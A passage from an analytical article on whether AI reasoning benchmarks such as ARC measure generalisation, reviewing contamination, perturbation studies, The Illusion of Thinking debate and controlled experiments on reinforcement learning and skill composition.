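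A rough calculation shows how the amount of practice matters. Suppose that a randomly generated practice task has a probability *q* of being close enough to a given hidden task for the model to manage the remaining step. After *N* independent practice tasks, the chance that at least one of them is close enough is

$$1-(1-q)^N\approx 1-e^{-Nq}.$$

If *q* is one in 100,000, ten thousand practice tasks cover about 10% of the hidden tasks, and a million cover practically all of them. A model that reasons better can bridge a larger gap between practice and hidden tasks, which raises *q*. But the score depends only on the product *Nq*, so a model with ten times another's *q* and a tenth of its practice tasks gets the same score. Forecasters care about fields where nobody has generated practice tasks, and there the two models would differ.

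If a generator never produces anything close to the hidden tasks, *q* is zero and more practice doesn't help. This may be why Nguyen and Trinh gained nothing from nearly 96,000 artificial puzzles that looked unlike ARC's.

Contest teams have to publish their methods, so some of this practice is documented. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the 2025 winners used hundreds of thousands of artificial examples. The researchers could not determine whether larger commercial models scored higher because they reasoned better or because of contamination, the presence of test material, or something very close to it, in the training data.

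### Gemini 3 and ARC's colour code

People see ARC grids in colour, but a language model usually receives them as digits, in an arbitrary code where 0 stands for black, 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

Chollet and colleagues infer that ARC data are well represented in the model. Coincidence is an unlikely explanation, because a model that randomly gave two digits different colours from ARC's ten would get both right once in 90 tries on average, and nothing called for it to mention colours at all.

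The quotation shows that Gemini had learned the code and connected it with grids of digits. It could have learned this from ordinary web pages, because ARC's public software and many articles about the test include the code. The quotation doesn't show that Google trained the model on generated puzzles, that any hidden task had leaked, or that learning the code helped the model find a rule.

Chollet and colleagues nevertheless concluded that practice on similar material was raising scores, though they could not determine by how much. A forecaster therefore can't tell how much of Gemini's 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 came from practice. Only the developer could measure this directly, by training the same model twice, once with ARC-like material and once without.

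### Practice on games before the autumn of 2026

The foundation expected the same problem with ARC-AGI-3. Its technical report warns of "domain-specific overfitting", which includes training a model on many synthetic games that resemble the real ones. The official leaderboard is meant to discount such preparation "to the extent possible". Faisal went further when announcing the first interim contest prize, writing that the hidden games "can't be memorized". That is true of their exact solutions, but a model can practice on similar games without them.

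Developers had plenty of material to start from. The 25 public games had been available since March, and by the time ARC Prize analyzed GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, people and AI systems had played ARC-AGI-3 games more than a million times. Scores on the public games were by then useless for testing whether a system could handle unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize itself released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

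A model can also learn about the public games from text written by another model. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent running GPT-5.6 that won all 183 public levels. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 after learning from manuals written by GPT-5.6. Developers can do this without changing any weights, so inspecting a model's training data would not reveal it.

At least one leading contest entry used a model trained with the entry's own tools. Frieder recorded the agent's runs and used reinforcement learning on such records to train the weights for one ARC-AGI-3 submission, which switched to those weights six hours into its nine-hour run. This training was allowed because it didn't use the test games, but it means the entry's score reflects preparation for this kind of task as well as the underlying model's general ability.

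ARC Prize's account of GPT-6 Astra's results doesn't discuss what the model had practised on, and the results are ambiguous on that point. The foundation's argument about dense coverage is that heavy practice leaves a model with less to work out during a test. Astra's score of 96.7% with reasoning switched off, in the Provider Adapter, is consistent with heavy practice. So is its use of about half as many moves as people, since a player who has seen thousands of similar games has less to explore. But a very capable model that had never practised on such games might also achieve both results.

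At the same setting, Astra's score fell to 35.2% in the Standard harness, where it could carry forward only its visible notes. This is evidence against Astra already knowing the rules of particular games, because a player who knew them would lose much less by forgetting its earlier thinking. Astra may still have practised the general skill of figuring out small games, which would help with any hidden game and perhaps with little else.

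### Changing the surface or the logic

Outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's training, but they can test the model on altered problems. One method changes a problem's surface details but keeps its logic, so a model that has learned the rule should do as well as before. The other changes the logic of a familiar-looking problem so that a memorised answer or procedure is wrong.

The orange L puzzle shows why a change of surface can matter. Here is its test input in ARC's digits, with 5 for grey and 7 for orange, and again in arbitrary symbols:

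```
0 0 0 0 7        ! ! ! ! ^
0 5 0 0 0        ! % ! ! !
0 5 0 0 0        ! % ! ! !
0 5 5 0 0        ! % % ! !
0 0 0 0 0        ! ! ! ! !
```

In the first example, the square is red (2) and the single cell is green (3). In the second, the bar is blue (1) and the single cell is yellow (4). The single cell always has the higher number, so the rule "paint the large shape in the highest number" fits both examples and also produces the orange L. Someone looking at colours would be unlikely to think of this rule. Replacing the digits with the symbols, which have no obvious order, removes the shortcut but doesn't affect the intended rule. Swapping the two colours in the test input would also expose the shortcut, because the right answer would then be a grey L and the shortcut would still produce an orange one.

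Beger, Yi and colleagues, from Melanie Mitchell's research group at the Santa Fe Institute, tested GPT-5.2 with digits and with the symbols in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). On the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the model averaged 79% over two runs with digits and 65% over two runs with symbols. Runs with the same encoding differed by only about 4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop. On ARC-AGI-2, the average fell from 23% with digits to 15% with symbols.

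To turn the first drop into an estimate, let *r* be the share of tasks that the model can solve without help from the familiar code, and let *m* be the share of the other tasks that familiarity enables it to solve. If the symbols remove this help and have no other effect, the scores before and after the change are

$$A=r+(1-r)\,m,\qquad A'=r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac{A-A'}{1-A'}=\frac{0.79-0.65}{1-0.65}=0.4.$$

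On these assumptions, familiarity with the digits rescued 40% of the tasks that GPT-5.2 would otherwise have failed.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Language models have processed far more tables of digits than tables of percent signs and exclamation marks, so the symbols may make grids harder to read even for a model that never trained on ARC. In that case, the drop would be larger than the effect of ARC practice. But a model that has practised recolouring shapes many times may still recognise the rule in symbols, so practice may also account for much of the remaining 65%. Practice may therefore have contributed more or less than the 14-point drop. Beger and colleagues, who call the experiment preliminary, conclude more narrowly that GPT-5.2 had become overfitted to ARC's digits.

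### Altered mathematics problems, 2023 to 2026

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, first released in 2023, Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks. The altered tasks included addition in base 9, where one carries at nine instead of ten, so that 35 + 47 makes 83; programming in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0; and chess with the starting positions of knights and bishops swapped. The team also asked simple control questions to check that the models understood the changes. GPT-4 and the other models of the time usually did better than chance under the new rules but far worse than under the original ones. The altered sums of O'Brien and colleagues follow the same design, except that the model has to infer the new rule from examples.

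GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024, changes the surface details of problems from GSM8K, a public set of school word problems. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) explains that the names and numbers in each problem become blanks, which a program can fill in many ways. "Mia buys 4 bags of 6 apples" might become "Omar buys 7 bags of 9 apples". In another version, Mirzadeh's team inserted a clause that doesn't affect the answer, for example that five of the apples are green. A model that had learned to subtract whatever number comes last would get this version wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 65%, and the team concluded that language models match patterns and do not genuinely reason.

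Later tests suggest that this conclusion depended partly on the models. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) repeated GSM-Symbolic with newer models and still found a drop for every one. But some versions of the test add one or two steps to the calculation. A drop on those versions is weak evidence of memorisation, because the problems are harder.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports very different results from the same 100 starting problems. Golsefid reworded them, added spelling mistakes, changed the layout and inserted irrelevant sentences, making 4,473 tests. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 98.0% on the originals and 96.6% on the versions with irrelevant sentences, in an average that gives more weight to heavily changed problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score did not drop when irrelevant sentences were added, while that of the older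 and smaller GPT-4o mini fell from 89.3% to 68.3%. The inserted sentences were not the ones Mirzadeh and colleagues used, so the sizes of the drops aren't directly comparable, but stronger models evidently became much harder to distract.

Golsefid's answer-preserving changes keep the original numbers, so the right answer is the same as in the published problem. A model that had memorised the answer could pass every one of these tests if it recognised the problem. GSM-Symbolic rules this out by using new numbers.

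Golsefid's tests include questions for which the memorised answer is wrong because the altered problem has no answer. When a problem lacked a necessary fact, the four models detected the omission 92–95% of the time, which is hard to explain by recall. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini detected it only 7–8% of the time and usually did the arithmetic anyway. Phi-4-mini, the smallest of the four models, detected it 47% of the time, so general ability alone does not explain this weakness.

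*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 kinds of alteration to problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a selective American high-school math competition. The alterations range from replaced words to distorted text and visual layouts. On average, GPT-5.4's scores fell by 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Some open models scored zero on certain distortions, though every model did fairly well on problems with replaced words.

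Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, which the benchmark's report calls an anomaly. The same model scored 93% on ARC-AGI-1, so a general inability to reason isn't a convincing explanation. Without examples of the failed answers, we can't tell whether Opus misread the distorted text, ran out of space or declined to decode it. Forecasters who had tested only Opus or only GPT-5.4 would have reached opposite conclusions about whether frontier models of early 2026 depended heavily on familiar wording.

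### Grids as pictures

Researchers can change an ARC puzzle's surface much more drastically by giving the model a picture instead of text. Mitchell (2023) reported in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* that the version of GPT-4 that accepts images did substantially worse than the text version. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a collection designed to be easy for people, in which each puzzle centres on one of 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

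Two years later, Beger and colleagues found an even larger difference between text and image scores with reasoning models. On ConceptARC's 480 test inputs, OpenAI's o3 scored 77.1% with text and 5.6% with images. People, who saw images, scored 73.0%. When o3 could also run Python, its image score rose to 29.2%, while its text score hardly changed.

Much of o3's drop of more than 70 points came from trouble seeing and drawing the grids, so the drop doesn't show that o3 knew only how to manipulate digits. The team had asked for a written rule along with each grid. With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the inputs and produced the right grid for 29.2%. It had found some rules that it couldn't apply, so the image score underestimated how often it had understood a puzzle. Models often misjudged the size of the grid in the picture, which makes the answer wrong even when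 the rule is right.

### Right answers from unintended rules

The written rules also revealed the opposite error with text. The team sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fit the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the values that occur least often, sorting them and returning the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and happens to give the right answer, but it ignores the colours' positions.

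In the condition with text and Python, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. A model might not have used its written rule to reach its answer, but in the cases that Beger and colleagues checked by hand, the grid matched the stated rule more than 90% of the time.

The comparison with people is less secure. About 19% of the human rules that came with correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these were unintended, which is an extreme assumption, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. If they resembled the rules that could be classified, it would be about 9%. People also saw colours and had no digits to sort, so they could not have used many of the models' shortcuts. Beger and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people given digits would use these shortcuts.

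An unintended rule isn't necessarily bad reasoning, since nothing in the numbers a model receives indicates that their order is meant to be irrelevant. Such rules are a problem for forecasters because they stop working when incidental features change, and a puzzle with one test input is unlikely to reveal this.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, address this by testing each rule on ten inputs. If colours varied at random, the "highest number" shortcut for the orange L would be right about half the time on a single input, and right on all ten only once in 1,024 tries. Recent models may have trained on the original ConceptARC puzzles, which have been public since 2023. Mondorf and colleagues made 1,600 new ones with a generator that combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action.

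Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model tested, answered 63.5% of the individual inputs correctly, but every model solved all ten inputs for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model with 63.5% accuracy either knew a rule perfectly or not at all, it would solve all ten for 63.5% of the puzzles. If its successes were independent, it would do so for about 1%. The actual result lies between these figures, which suggests that models had a dependable rule for some puzzles and an unreliable one for many others. Mistakes in copying a grid would also lower the result, so inconsistent answers don't always mean that a model used a shortcut. The team did not test commercial frontier models, which may be more consistent.

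Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity as they worked on the puzzles. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar patterns of activity even when their rules and layouts differed a lot. This is some evidence that the models had formed general ideas rather than merely matching whole puzzles. But practice on many recolouring puzzles could have produced those ideas, so the finding doesn't show how a model would handle an operation it had never practised.

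### Whether people's scores drop as well

Beger and colleagues cite studies of letter puzzles, such as working out what *ijk* becomes if *abc* becomes *abd*. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on some variations that left people's scores unaffected. These variations were evidently not harder in themselves, so the comparison with people strengthens the evidence that the models depend on familiar material.

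In other cases people rely heavily on familiar material. In a 1982 experiment by the psychologists Griggs and Cox, students had to decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. When the rule was about the legal drinking age, nearly three-quarters of them chose correctly. When a rule with the same logical form was about letters and numbers, almost nobody did. The students reasoned better about a situation they understood, and the difference in results doesn't show that they had memorised the first answer or that they couldn't reason.

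Many people would likewise make more mistakes adding in base 9 than in base 10. A fair comparison gives people and models the same original and altered problems and compares how much each group's score changes. Few of the tests of language models do this. Without it, a drop in a model's score shows only that its performance depends on the feature that changed.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

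In June 2025, Apple researchers led by Parshin Shojaee and including Mirzadeh published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which kept the rules of four puzzles fixed and made the puzzles larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. As they approached that size, they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The researchers took these results as a sign that the models had not learned to reason in a general way.

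The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Alex Lawsen wrote with the AI model Claude Opus. It objected that the models had to write out every move. The shortest solution for *N* discs has 2^*N* − 1 moves, so 15 discs need 32,767. At about ten tokens a move, that is roughly 330,000 tokens, but the models were limited to about 64,000. Some models wrote that they would stop because the list was getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models wrote one that worked.

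The token limit makes the largest versions impossible, but it doesn't explain the whole result, because the models were already failing at ten discs, which need 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens. The success with programs is also weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks and a model could have recalled the program.

Small errors offer a better explanation of the sudden collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the whole list with probability

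$$p^{\,2^N-1}.$$

With *p* = 0.995, or one mistake in 200 moves, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 86% for five discs, 28% for eight and 0.6% for ten. The model is equally reliable on each move throughout, so the collapse needn't mean that it reasons only on small puzzles. This also explains why the correct procedure helped so little, since knowing it doesn't prevent slips. It doesn't explain the shorter chains of thought, which may mean that the models gave up.

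The second objection concerned a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the researchers included such versions and counted the models' answers as failures. This mistake in the test has little effect on the conclusion, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 crossings.

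The same model could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the internet, so few had probably appeared in the model's training data. Neither objection accounts for this difference, which is the paper's best evidence that familiarity mattered. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi has a simple procedure that determines each move, whereas a river crossing requires the solver to look ahead and reject moves that leave the wrong people together. To separate familiarity from difficulty, the researchers would have needed a puzzle as rare as the river crossing that could be solved by a procedure as simple as the Tower of Hanoi's.

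## Experiments where the training data are fully known

Shojaee and colleagues could only suppose that the models they tested had been trained on few river-crossing puzzles, because the developers had not published the training data. Other researchers avoid this problem by generating the training data themselves. They train a model on some skills, leave out certain combinations of those skills or all problems above a certain length, and then test the model on what they left out. Since they produced every training example, they know that the test problems are outside the training distribution. The drawback is that the models are usually small and the tasks artificial.

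### Two operations on strings of letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and to write down the string after each, as a simple chain of thought.

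The models got everything right on pairs of operations they had been trained on. Zhao and colleagues then trained models on three of the four pairs, withholding the one that moves the first letter to the end twice. On the withheld pair, the models' full answers were right 0.01% of the time. They always wrote the first string correctly but almost always got the second one wrong. The team explains that the models followed the most similar pair in their training data. Given APPLE, such a model would correctly write PPLEA but then replace the letters, giving CCYRN, instead of moving another letter to get PLEAP.

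Models trained to apply the two different operations in only one order were then asked to apply them in the reverse order. They got every final answer right and every intermediate string wrong. The order does not affect the result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way), so the models could use the order from training and still answer correctly. A test that checked only final answers would have recorded perfect generalisation.

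Changes in length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. Models trained only on problems with a fixed number of steps failed on problems with a different number.

The team concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and supports this with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

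$$R_{\text{test}}\le \hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where *R* is the average error, *B* the largest possible error on one question, *n* the number of training examples and Δ the difference between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem gives only an upper limit. For a withheld pair, the training and test data have nothing in common, so Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*, twice the largest error that is possible at all. It therefore allows anything from perfect success to complete failure, and the case for a mirage depends on the experiments.

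Those experiments did little to push the models towards learning a general method. Two operations form only four pairs, and a model can do perfectly in training by learning three fixed procedures. The failure was also easy to repair. When Zhao and colleagues added examples of the unseen kind, the models learned it quickly with those examples making up only about 0.015% of the data. So little data could hardly have taught them the operations from nothing, so they must already have had most of what they needed, although they still had to see the answer pattern first.

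### Three kinds of new mathematics problem

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, used the same design for mathematics at roughly the level of AIME, an American high-school competition. They wrote 40 problem generators and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on 1,000 problems at a time. They controlled only this last stage of training. The problems they withheld from it may not have been new to the model, because Qwen's earlier training data are not public.

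Exploratory tests give a model harder versions of problems it was trained on, such as counting the rectangles in a 12-sided figure after training on octagons. On logic puzzles, where the model started at 30%, training raised accuracy by 61 percentage points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common divisors, accuracy at the hardest level stayed at 3% even after training on all four easier levels.

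Compositional tests combine two skills that the model practised separately. For example, the model learns to find the roots of a polynomial and the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, and then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training improved the separate skills, in one case by nearly 70 points, but usually brought little improvement on the combinations and none on this one.

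Transformative tests look familiar but need a different method. In training, the model learned to solve cubic equations by trying out likely fractions. The test included

$$x^5+10x^3+20x-4=0,$$

which has no fraction as a solution. Substituting *x* = *t* − 2/*t* turns it into *t*⁵ − 32/*t*⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic equation in *t*⁵. After training, accuracy on such problems remained near zero in most settings. On one set of matrix problems the model had solved 70% before training, and practice with the usual method lowered this by 30 points.

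Sun and colleagues also tested leading models of early 2025 on problems of increasing size, and accuracy eventually fell to zero, as it had in *The Illusion of Thinking*. Accumulated small errors could explain the Tower of Hanoi results, but they don't fully explain these. In DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts at one type of matrix problem, the share of text spent on calculation fell from about 65% at the easiest level to below 40% at the hardest, while the calculations became more accurate and the model guessed more.

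### Pass@k and the limits of the base model

If reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, it may make a model better at producing solutions it could already find occasionally, without enabling it to solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Pass@*k* is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model generates *n* answers to a problem and *c* of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

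$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked from the *n* are all wrong. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 50%.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Reinforcement learning raises A to 60% and lowers B to zero. Pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt, rises from 5.5% to 30%. Pass@256 is the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts. The base model is practically certain to solve A in that many attempts and has a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ = 92% chance of solving B, so its pass@256 is 96%. The trained model's pass@256 is 50% because it never solves B. Training has therefore raised the success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems the model can solve from two to one.

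Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. For Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of training, the results were:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once, and the same model after reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among those 23. The base model also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions. The team concluded that the reinforcement learning of the time did not produce new reasoning. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

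With so many attempts, a model could reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 5 of the 6 AIME problems they could judge, so guessing doesn't explain the result. Still, a user who can't tell which of 256 answers is correct gains little from a high pass@256. A high score matters most in fields such as programming and formal proof, where a computer can check every attempt.

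### Learning to compose functions

Mingjie Liu and colleagues got a different result in *ProRL* (2025), which used much longer reinforcement learning. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises the result as showing that prolonged training let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve even with extensive sampling. But when a base model's training text is unknown, it is hard to tell whether such solutions were absent or just rare.

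In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 25 string operations meaningless names such as func_16, so that a model could not know what they did without being taught. For example, if *f* removes repeated letters and *g* reverses a string, then *g*(*f*(balloon)) is *g*(balon), or nolab. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, with the definitions hidden and a reward only for the right final string. The tests used combinations of functions that had never appeared together in the reinforcement learning.

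After reinforcement learning only on pairs of functions, the model's accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Reinforcement learning on single functions left both near zero. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, also left both near zero. Even when it used the same pairs, accuracy on chains of three never exceeded 2.6%.

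On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's advantage over the base model shrank as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer chains the advantage grew with more attempts. On chains of five, it rose from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that the earlier studies had mostly used problems that base models could already solve, so training had little to add. They also suggest that OMEGA's models failed to combine skills because their training had not rewarded doing so.

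The skill carried over to a second task, Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on pairs of string functions raised accuracy on three-number problems from about 17% to 35% in a model that had separately learned the basics of Countdown, but a model without those basics failed completely.

A model that handles longer chains of steps may have learned to combine skills or merely to keep going for longer. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separates the two by examining the structure of Countdown solutions. The solutions (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) and 9 − (8 ÷ (5 − 3)) both use four numbers, but the first has two independent halves, while in the second each step sits inside another on the right. Trained models could solve problems with more numbers and with structures they hadn't seen before. However, they learned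 balanced structures like the first example earlier and remained unreliable on those nested to the right, so length alone doesn't predict which problems a model will fail. Nesting to the right may be harder because a model writing from left to right has to commit to "9 −" before it has written the rest.

### When reinforcement learning has something to reward

The training algorithm itself explains much of the disagreement. In the common method GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ (1 if correct, 0 if not) gets the weight

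$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, that chance falls to 1.6%.

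In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights entirely on data they had generated themselves. Pre-training used word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems of varying difficulty, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, also raised pass@128 on longer problems, by up to 42%. Training on problems that were much too hard or too easy helped less.

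The model also needed some pre-training on a problem's setting. Zhang and colleagues wrote problems with the same logic in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. If a setting made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, reinforcement learning failed to extend the model's skill to it. If the setting made up 1%, all of it simple two-operation problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill even to problems with 20 operations.

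Experiments in three papers from 2026 seem to contradict Yuan and colleagues. In *Select and Improve*, models that had mastered separate algebra problems gained nothing from reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems unless they had first studied worked examples of chains of two. *Compositional Self-Improvement* reports that a model trained directly with reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy, while a model that had first studied worked combinations started at about 40% and reached 50%. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, models that had learned only single operations solved at most 1% of two-operation programming tasks, even after reinforcement learning and with 64 attempts at each task.

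In the last two cases the models almost never succeeded at the start, so there was almost nothing to reward. Yuan and colleagues' model practised on pairs, which are much easier than chains of four, and it had already encountered nested functions in its general language training. This probably explains most of the conflict between the results, though differences between the tasks may also matter. It is harder to explain one result in *Irreducible Supervision* this way. When the models started with some ability to combine operations, reinforcement learning gave them a 2-point advantage at 64 attempts, but the advantage had disappeared by 512 attempts.

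The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can build new methods comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, who could check every step. They pre-trained a small model on invented rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing *ae* with *c* or *bc* with *a*. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce long strings to a single symbol within 256 tokens, rewarding only the right symbol. On the two hardest levels, the pre-trained model had solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After this training, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

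It did so by inventing shortcuts. For example, it went straight from *bae* to *a*, skipping the intermediate *bc*, although its pre-training rules didn't include that step. It reused many of these shortcuts on later problems. Rejection fine-tuning also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid because it copied every step of a successful attempt, including the bad ones. Models learned shortcuts reliably only if their pre-training data showed reductions in sequence. Seeing the same number of isolated reductions didn't help.

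The token limit somewhat exaggerates this result. The step-by-step solutions to the harder problems don't fit into 256 tokens, so the pre-trained model might have solved more of them with extra space. The experiment does show that training produced valid compressed steps, which are new methods even if longer solutions could have reached the same answers.

The team repeated the test on logic circuits with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pre-trained language model. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the step-by-step method, with 16 attempts at each. Before that, it had rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. It also correctly simplified "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X on 7 of 9 circuits, although no training problem had required this. Y exclusive-or Y is always false, so it adds nothing to X. The model had practised related simplifications, so this was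 a modest step beyond its training.

### From small models to frontier systems

Some of these findings will probably hold for larger models. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends when they fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion weights. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models with 4 to 30 billion weights on pairs of real mathematics problems, where solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, the smallest model then scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary practice, and the largest scored 78%, compared with 58%. The need for an occasional success also follows from the algorithm, so it doesn't depend on the model's size.

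The failures are less likely to carry over to frontier models. A model trained on only two operations has had no opportunity to learn that operations can be combined in general, while a frontier model has trained on millions of programs and proofs that combine them. If a tiny share of relevant data was enough to repair the failure in Zhao and colleagues' models, the much broader training of a frontier system may prevent many such failures. Zhao's test also supplied no examples of the withheld pair, whereas GPT-5 worked out most of O'Brien's altered arithmetic rules from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. The 450 training steps in the table from Yue and colleagues are weak evidence of what far longer training can do. They left that question open and suggested that models might find new methods by interacting repeatedly with an environment.

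By late 2026, AI systems had also solved famous open problems in mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with the view that chains of thought fail once a problem differs moderately from the training data. It fits well with the findings of Yuan and Abdulsalam, because a new proof can combine familiar steps in a way nobody had tried. The small-model experiments are therefore better evidence about what makes new combinations learnable than about the limits of frontier systems. Applying them to a frontier system requires knowing which problems it already solves occasionally, and developers seldom publish that.

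### Telling a new skill from better retrieval

Even a large gap in pass@*k* doesn't prove that a model has learned a new method. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the problem once in about 170,000 attempts, so its chance of success in 1,024 attempts is 0.6%. If training raises each step to 95%, the model succeeds in 60% of attempts. The problem goes from practically unsolvable to easy, although the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

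For a forecaster, that may count as new ability, since nobody would have run 170,000 attempts at every problem. But the two explanations imply different results on other problems. If training only made known solutions more likely, the advantage should shrink with more attempts and disappear when the researchers withhold the combinations those solutions use. If training made individual steps more reliable, it should help wherever those steps occur. If it taught a new general skill in combining components, that skill should also work with components the model has never combined, and in a second field where it knows only the basics, as in Yuan's Countdown test.

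The most convincing result would come from a single model whose entire training data the researchers knew. The base model would fail in many attempts with ample room to write, and the trained model would solve withheld combinations by valid steps that the researchers could check. No experiment described here meets all of these conditions. Abdulsalam and colleagues' grammar model comes closest on the training data and the steps, but it had a tight token limit and was tested on only one task. Yuan and colleagues tested a second task, but they didn't know their base model's pre-training text. A transformative problem like OMEGA's fifth-degree equation would be an even harder test, because combining the practised methods doesn't solve it.

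## Whether ARC scores match success on other new problems

Outsiders can't run controlled training experiments on a frontier model, but they can compare its ARC score with its results elsewhere. If the puzzles measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems, models that score higher on them should also do better on other unfamiliar problems. GPT-5.6 Sol did not fit this expectation in July 2026. It had settled a famous mathematical conjecture but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This mismatch is more surprising if benchmark scores usually agree closely.

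### What a valid test has to do

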